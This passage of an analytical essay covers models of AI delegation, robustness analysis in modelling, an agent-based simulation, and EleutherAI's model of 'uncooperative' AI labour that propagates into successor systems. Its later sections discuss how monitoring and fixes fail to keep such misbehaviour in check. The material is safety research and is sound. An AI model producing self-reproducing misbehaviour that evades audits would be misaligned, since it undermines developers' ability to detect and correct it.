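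The simulations lead to three main outcomes. Firms that put enough effort into understanding their tasks can expand their use of AI safely. Others enter a "centralization spiral", in which restrictions send decisions to a central office that develops a backlog. Still others use a lot of AI but gain little from it. Firms often benefit most when they devote an intermediate share of their resources to delegation.

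Restrictions don't necessarily return decisions to the people who used to make them. In the centralization spiral, local teams lose flexibility and learn less, while the central office gains control over how the firm uses AI. The model measures the firm's results rather than human influence, but it does show that delegation can provoke resistance, a possibility Sahoo's equation leaves out.

Law can restrict delegation before anything goes wrong. Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, requires every company director to be a natural person, and the UK requires at least one to be. Under the Delaware rule, all 126 minimal coalitions on a nine-seat board consist entirely of humans. But an AI could still control the agenda, and the directors could approve everything it recommends. Fagan expects managers of highly automated companies to become more like trustees, who protect property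 and make few business decisions.

A simple equation can combine the pressure to delegate with an institution's ability to resist. Let D be the share of decisions delegated to AI. Suppose competition adds 5 percentage points a year, while restrictions remove an amount that depends on both the problems caused by delegation and the remaining human capacity, 1 − D. The yearly change in D is then

0.05 − 0.25 × D × (1 − D).

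Delegation starts at zero, rises to about 28% and stops. If a sudden change pushes it above about 72%, too few capable people remain to restrict it, and it continues to 100%. From anywhere between these two levels, it falls back to 28%.

Stronger competitive pressure can remove the lower resting point. If competition adds 7 percentage points a year instead of 5, restrictions can no longer offset it at any level of delegation, and delegation rises from 28% to 72% in about 40 years. If the pressure returns to 5 points before delegation reaches 72%, delegation falls back, but if it returns later, delegation keeps rising.

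Now suppose the institution's ability to impose restrictions doesn't depend on how much it has delegated, perhaps because an independent regulator keeps its own experts. The yearly change becomes

0.05 − 0.25 × D.

Delegation then settles at 20%, or at 28% under the stronger pressure, and returns to that level from any starting point. The regulator has this effect only if it can enforce its decisions and its own staff don't come to rely on the same AI.

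## Testing which assumptions carry a result: two simulations

In the equations for restricting delegation, the risk that delegation would reach 100% disappeared when an independent regulator replaced an institution that loses its own capacity. In robustness analysis, the modeller makes such replacements systematically, changing the assumptions separately and together to find out which ones the result depends on.

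### What agreement between models can show

Population biologists took up robustness analysis because they had no general theory for judging how much their simplifications distorted their results. In 1966 Richard Levins argued that a result is more trustworthy if several models with different simplifications all lead to it. Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, quotes Levins's slogan, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", and explains the method with predator-prey models.

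In the simplest of these models, the average number of predators per prey animal is

(prey growth rate × predators born per prey animal caught) / predator death rate.

A pesticide that kills both species lowers the prey growth rate and raises the predator death rate, so the ratio of predators to prey falls. If the growth rate is 1, the death rate is 0.5 and each catch leads to 0.1 predator births, there are 20 predators for every 100 prey. If the pesticide then lowers the growth rate by 0.2 and raises the death rate by 0.2, there are 11. Spraying therefore increases the proportion of prey, which may be the pest the farmer wanted to remove.

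The same model predicts that both populations will rise and fall in a regular cycle forever. It no longer predicts this if food or space limits the number of prey even slightly, but the pesticide result still holds. The pesticide result also holds when there is a limit on how much each predator can eat. Weisberg therefore calls the pesticide result robust, but not the endless cycle.

Weisberg divides the method into four steps, some of which can overlap. The modeller compares a varied group of models to find a result they share, then looks for the common structure that produces it. Next, the modeller interprets that structure as a description of something real, and finally finds out which further changes break the link between structure and result. The method produces a conditional statement that Weisberg calls a robust theorem. For the baseline, the theorem could be that, other things being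 equal, if the ratio of human-run to AI-run output falls by a constant proportion each period, the human-run share of total output tends to zero.

Such a statement doesn't establish that the human-run share of output is shrinking. The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober objected that agreement among models guarantees a true result only if at least one of the models is true, and modellers usually know that all of theirs are simplified. Weisberg replies that confidence in a robust theorem comes from earlier evidence that the kind of mathematics used can represent the kind of system being studied. To apply the theorem to a real case, someone still has to show that the common structure is present and that nothing else overrides it.

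### The objection that models share their mistakes

*Buyer beware* (Odenbaugh and Alexandrova, 2011) argues that robustness analysis is a way to discover hypotheses, not to confirm them, partly because models in the same field are rarely independent. If every model contains the same false assumption, they can all produce the same false result. For example, Gan's formula and the argument by Catalini, Hui and Wu both imply that the share of output that is checked will fall. Both assume that AI output grows faster than people's capacity to check it, so their agreement is not evidence for that assumption.

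In *Robustness Redux*, Odenbaugh (2013) raises another objection to robustness analysis. When a modeller replaces a doubtful assumption, the replacement is either true or another simplification. If it is true, the modeller could have used it from the start without needing robustness analysis. Otherwise, the modeller has exchanged one false assumption for another.

Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, reply that replacing one false assumption with another can still be informative. They distinguish substantial assumptions, which describe the cause being studied, from tractability assumptions, which only make the mathematics manageable. Their example is a theory of why firms cluster in one region. Some versions assume that transport costs rise linearly with distance, while others assume that a fraction of the goods "melts" on the way, like an iceberg.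 Neither assumption is accurate, but in both versions firms cluster when transport is cheap enough, firms have strong market power and large-scale production saves enough money. The result therefore seems to depend on the size of transport costs and not on exactly how they vary with distance.

Both versions assume that transport costs more over longer distances. Kuorikoski and colleagues accept this because the assumption is realistic. They consider two tractability assumptions independent if there is no prior reason to expect their errors to push the result in the same direction. They add that requiring assumptions to be entirely true would rule out every model.

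They also concede that robustness analysis cannot bring a field closer to the real causes if the field never questions its core assumptions. But they think this happens less often than Odenbaugh and Alexandrova do, because researchers gain from showing that a rival's result is fragile. Neither side treats agreement among models as a substitute for data. In the clustering example, robustness analysis removes a worry about the shape of the cost curve, but evidence about real transport costs has to come from elsewhere.

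### Parameters, functional forms and structure

A modeller can change a model's parameters, functional forms or structure. A parameter is a number, such as r in the baseline. A functional form is the shape of a relationship, such as the assumption that r is the same in every period. The structure is the set of actors and processes in the model. The table shows changes made one at a time to the baseline, where the human-run share starts at 90% and r is 0.9.

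| Change | What kind of change | Human-run share falls below half | Long-run share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | After 21 periods | 0% |
| r is 0.95 | Parameter | After 43 periods | 0% |
| The share itself, not the ratio, shrinks by 10% each period | Functional form | After 6 periods | 0% |
| The 10% disadvantage shrinks by a tenth each period | Functional form | Never | 76% |
| People also take back 1% of AI-run activity each period | Structure | After 25 periods | 10% |

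The decline to zero depends on the disadvantage lasting. If human-run firms gradually catch up, so that r rises from 0.9 to 0.91, then 0.919 and so on towards 1, their share falls at first but levels off above zero. The exact size of a lasting disadvantage, and whether the ratio or the share shrinks, affect only the speed of the decline. A modeller who tried every constant value of r between 0.8 and 0.99 would therefore call the decline robust and miss the effect of catching up.

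The last row adds a process the baseline leaves out, in which people take activities back. The long-run human-run share is then the rate at which they do so, divided by the 10% disadvantage. No value of r below 1 could produce a lasting human-run share in the original baseline, so a parameter search would never have found this outcome.

Falk and Tsoukalas tested their layoff model in all three ways. For instance, they changed how much income laid-off workers recover, let wages fall as layoffs spread, and allowed new firms to enter.

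### A result that holds at only one value

When r is exactly 1, the human-run share stays at 90% forever. Any departure from 1, however small, leads to a qualitatively different outcome.

| r | After 20 periods | After 200 periods | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 88% | 55% | 0% |
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 1.01 | 92% | 98.5% | 100% |

Real competition is unlikely to produce a ratio r of exactly 1 by chance, so anyone who predicts that human-run and AI-run firms will coexist needs a reason for r to return to 1 when it drifts away. A niche can provide one. In the niche equation from the section on winner-take-all competition, lowering r by 0.01 moves the resting point from 20% to 13% instead of to zero.

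The limit can also mislead in the other direction. With r at 0.99, the human-run share tends to zero, but people still run more than half the economy after 200 periods. If a period is a year, a lot could change in that time, including r. A forecast should therefore give the share at a stated date as well as in the limit. Early data may not distinguish the three paths, because they differ by only about four percentage points after 20 periods and ordinary fluctuations in market share could easily hide a gap that small.

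Some of the published models also change their results sharply when one assumption changes. In the two-team race with private information, an equilibrium with full safety appears only when enmity is exactly zero. In Jones and Tonetti's growth model, labour's long-run share can be zero or 100%, depending on whether people must always do a last few tasks, so a prediction of either extreme is only as reliable as the assumption about those tasks.

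### Changing two assumptions together

Testing assumptions one at a time can miss those that matter only in combination. Suppose that every human-run activity in the baseline belongs to a principal with the same control premium v, and that keeping control costs 200 per period. The table shows the human-run share in the long run.

| | r = 0.9 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| v = 150 | 0% | 0% |
| v = 250 | 0% | 90% |

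As in the baseline example, principals with v = 250 keep control but lose the market when r is 0.9, and those with v = 150 delegate even when r is 1. Raising v from 150 to 250 and r from 0.9 to 1 together increases the human-run share from zero to 90%. A modeller who tested each change separately would wrongly conclude that neither the control premium nor competition affects the outcome.

The starting values also affect which assumptions appear decisive. A modeller who began with v = 250 and r = 1 would find that lowering either one brings the share to zero, and would call both decisive, even though the equations are the same. A report that an assumption "makes no difference" is therefore incomplete without the values of the other assumptions. Similarly, a subsidy that removes the cost disadvantage could look useless in a trial among owners who don't care about control, but work well among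 owners who do.

Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. A model with ten assumptions, each with two settings, has 1,024 combinations. Modellers often sample many settings at random instead and look at the range of outcomes. This can reveal interactions between assumptions, but the results depend on the ranges they sample from.

### A simulation of artificial agents

Simulations make it harder to see which assumption produces a result, because the outcome emerges from thousands of small steps. *Do AI agents trump human agency?* (Monasterio Astobiza, 2025, *Discover Artificial Intelligence*) uses an agent-based model, a program in which many simulated individuals follow rules and respond to one another.

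The simulation has four types of agent: cooperators, who help hold the group together; defectors, who pursue their own gain; super-reciprocators, who strengthen cooperation; and free riders, who exploit the efforts of others. Monasterio Astobiza varied the population density, the available resources, the environmental stress, the network connecting the agents and how readily they adapt. He tracked 12 measures of the agents' behaviour over 157,097 iterations.

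Agents reached a strong consensus when density was below 0.4 and split into competing groups when it was above 0.8. Cooperation lasted only if the resource measure was at least 6. Alignment (here, how far the agents' behaviour converges on common goals) stayed between 0.28 and 0.37 in all conditions. Under low stress, the agents followed varied strategies. Moderate stress broke down their alignment, and high stress restored it, but the agents then behaved much more alike.

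In *When artificial agents begin to outperform us*, a post about the study, Monasterio Astobiza concludes that less room remains for human agency as artificial agents get better at aligning and optimising. The simulation can't test this because all four types are artificial agents. None represents a person, and none delegates a decision or has one to lose. The evidence about people comes from outside the simulation, mainly from research on AI systems that filter job applicants.

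Relabelling the agents shows that nothing in the simulation's numbers is specific to AI. If the four types were called human villagers instead of artificial agents, every number would stay the same. The results would then suggest that people cooperate when resources are plentiful and behave alike under stress, and Monasterio Astobiza does compare them to human societies.

A simulation that included people could still have its conclusion built into its rules. Suppose it has human and AI agents, and each type grows in proportion to its payoff. If the rules give AI agents a 5% higher payoff and they start as a tenth of the population, they make up half of it after 45 rounds and 99% after about 140. With equal payoffs, they stay at a tenth. This is the baseline with r at about 0.95, and a larger population or a more detailed environment would not make it better evidence that AI displaces people.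 Better evidence would require measuring the 5% advantage instead of assuming it.

Some of the study's results are less directly written into the rules. According to Monasterio Astobiza, no rule told the agents to value conformity, so its appearance under high stress is evidence of how the rules work together. The abstract also warns against mistaking such patterns for real intelligence. Other results lie closer to the definitions, since super-reciprocators are designed to strengthen cooperation in any population that contains them. A modeller could remove them and check whether the resource threshold stays at 6.

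Alignment never rose above 0.37 in the simulation, so the results don't test the post's further question of whether perfect alignment would suppress the diversity that human societies depend on. Alignment here also means agreement among agents, whereas in AI safety an aligned system is one that does what people want. Agents could agree completely with one another whether they were keeping people in charge or working against people's wishes.

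### EleutherAI's model of cooperative and uncooperative AI labour

In 2026 EleutherAI, an AI research organisation, published a model that makes it easier to find the assumptions its results are sensitive to. The model, written mainly by David Johnston, describes the labour that AI systems put into building the next generation of AI. Labour is uncooperative if later, better audits would flag it as misbehaviour and it also tends to produce more such labour in successor systems. All other labour is cooperative.

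The uncooperative share of labour moves towards the uncooperative share of newly produced labour. New uncooperative labour has two sources. Existing uncooperative labour reproduces itself, by default as effectively as cooperative labour does. Cooperative labour also produces some uncooperative labour by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage and sets at 0.062 per unit. Developers then find and fix part of the new uncooperative labour from both sources.

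In the central setting, the uncooperative share starts at 5% and settles at about 25%, well above the 10% line that EleutherAI uses to mark high risk, though it calls the line's exact position somewhat arbitrary. The share settles there because, under the model's equations, a 25% share reproduces itself. If 25 of 100 units of AI labour are uncooperative, they reproduce as 25, and leakage from the other 75 adds about 4.7. Fixes intercept 19% of this total, which leaves 24. Some of the intercepted work is lost, so total production is about 96, of which 24 is again 25%.

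At an uncooperative share of 10%, the same calculation puts about 12% of new production in the uncooperative pool, so the share rises. Fixes intercept 24% of uncooperative labour at that point, compared with 19% later, because monitoring covers less of the misbehaviour as the share grows. Between 10% and 25%, the forces raising and lowering the share are so nearly balanced that fairly small changes to a parameter can greatly change where it settles.

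### Which changes bring the share below 10%

EleutherAI looked for single changes that would keep the long-run share below the line.

| Parameter | Central value | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage from cooperative AI labour | 0.062 | About half |
| Reproduction of uncooperative labour, relative to cooperative labour | 1 | Below 0.7 |
| Monitoring effort, relative to AI development | Today's level | About 3 times as much |
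| Rate of fixing known problems | 1.27 | About 6 times as fast |

EleutherAI treats the first two mainly as facts about the world that researchers have yet to measure, and the last two as things developers could pay for. Monitoring that proved naturally easier than expected would have the same effect as spending more on it. Faster fixing has a limit, because developers can fix only the problems they have found. Even extremely high rates of fixing lower the share to only about 8%.

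Other parameters have little effect on the long-run share. It ends up in the same place whatever its starting level, however much leakage comes from human developers, and whether people or AI systems are better at monitoring. How quickly new systems replace old ones affects only how fast the share gets there. These are also robustness results, and they show where better measurement would help least.

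Smaller changes can work in combination. Solving EleutherAI's equations for the long run gives a share of about 14% if leakage is a third lower than in the central setting, and also about 14% if uncooperative labour reproduces 15% less effectively. Neither change is enough alone, but together they bring the share to about 9%. Each lowers the share by 11 percentage points separately, and both lower it by only 16 combined, so adding the separate effects would overstate the benefit.

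High leakage makes the other remedies much less effective. EleutherAI raised leakage to 0.9 to represent AI 2027, a published scenario in which AI becomes badly misaligned. At that rate, 30 times as much monitoring combined with 30 times faster fixing still left the share just above 10%, whereas tripling monitoring alone was enough at the central leakage rate. Developers therefore need to estimate leakage before they can tell how much safety work is enough.

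EleutherAI also drew seven parameters at random, and the uncooperative share stayed below 10% in 35% of the runs. That 35% is a share of the sampled settings, not a measured probability, and it depends on the ranges sampled. They include no case where uncooperative labour reproduces at less than 0.85 of the cooperative rate. The rate of fixing is the same in every run. In 18% of the draws, leakage comes from a tail of very high values, between 0.22 and 0.95. If all of those runs end badly, excluding them would raise the 35% to about 43%.

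Early observations helped to predict which runs would stay below the line, though not reliably. Of the runs in which observed misbehaviour was no higher than today's when AI labour equalled human labour, 60% stayed below the line, compared with 29% of those in which it was higher. Every good run had a bad counterpart whose observed misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of it indefinitely, so a good record can't prove that a path is safe.

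### What the model leaves out

The largest known effect comes from an assumption about what the data measure. EleutherAI treats all the misbehaviour developers observe today as if it reproduced itself in later systems. Most of it currently doesn't, but EleutherAI expects this to change. If only a tenth of misbehaviour reproduced itself, the long-run share would be about 1.5% instead of 25%. This reduction is larger than any single change in the table achieves at its threshold, and it requires no extra safety work.

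Leakage and reproduction also stay constant within each run. When EleutherAI let them fluctuate over time, the proportion of runs that stayed below 10% fell from 35% to between 20% and 29%, depending on how large and how extreme the fluctuations were. Randomly drawing constant values could not have revealed this effect, because letting the values fluctuate changes a functional form. Splitting each kind of labour into groups that reproduce at different rates could also change the result, because the most effective groups would grow fastest.

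Developers in the model don't move resources from expansion to safety when they see misbehaviour rise, which probably makes bad outcomes too common. Two other assumptions probably make them too rare, namely that uncooperative systems never actively oppose cooperative ones and that developers never run out of capacity to fix the problems they find. EleutherAI therefore considers the model less informative once the uncooperative share is above 10%, so the figure of 25% is better evidence that the share passes 10% than of where it levels off. The model also assumes that fixes never block good work by mistake, so it can't show how much good work tighter control would block.

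People's own share of the work falls towards zero in every run, including the safe ones, because human labour is fixed while AI labour grows without limit. People do five-sixths of the work of building AI at the start, half when AI labour equals human labour, and an eleventh when there is ten times as much AI labour as human labour. No setting of the other parameters changes this. By the baseline's measure, the influence share would tend to zero even if all AI labour were cooperative. People's control would then depend on whether cooperative systems kept acting on people's wishes. EleutherAI suggests that the model could be adapted to study gradual disempowerment but has not done so. An adapted version would have to let people decide how much of the work to keep.
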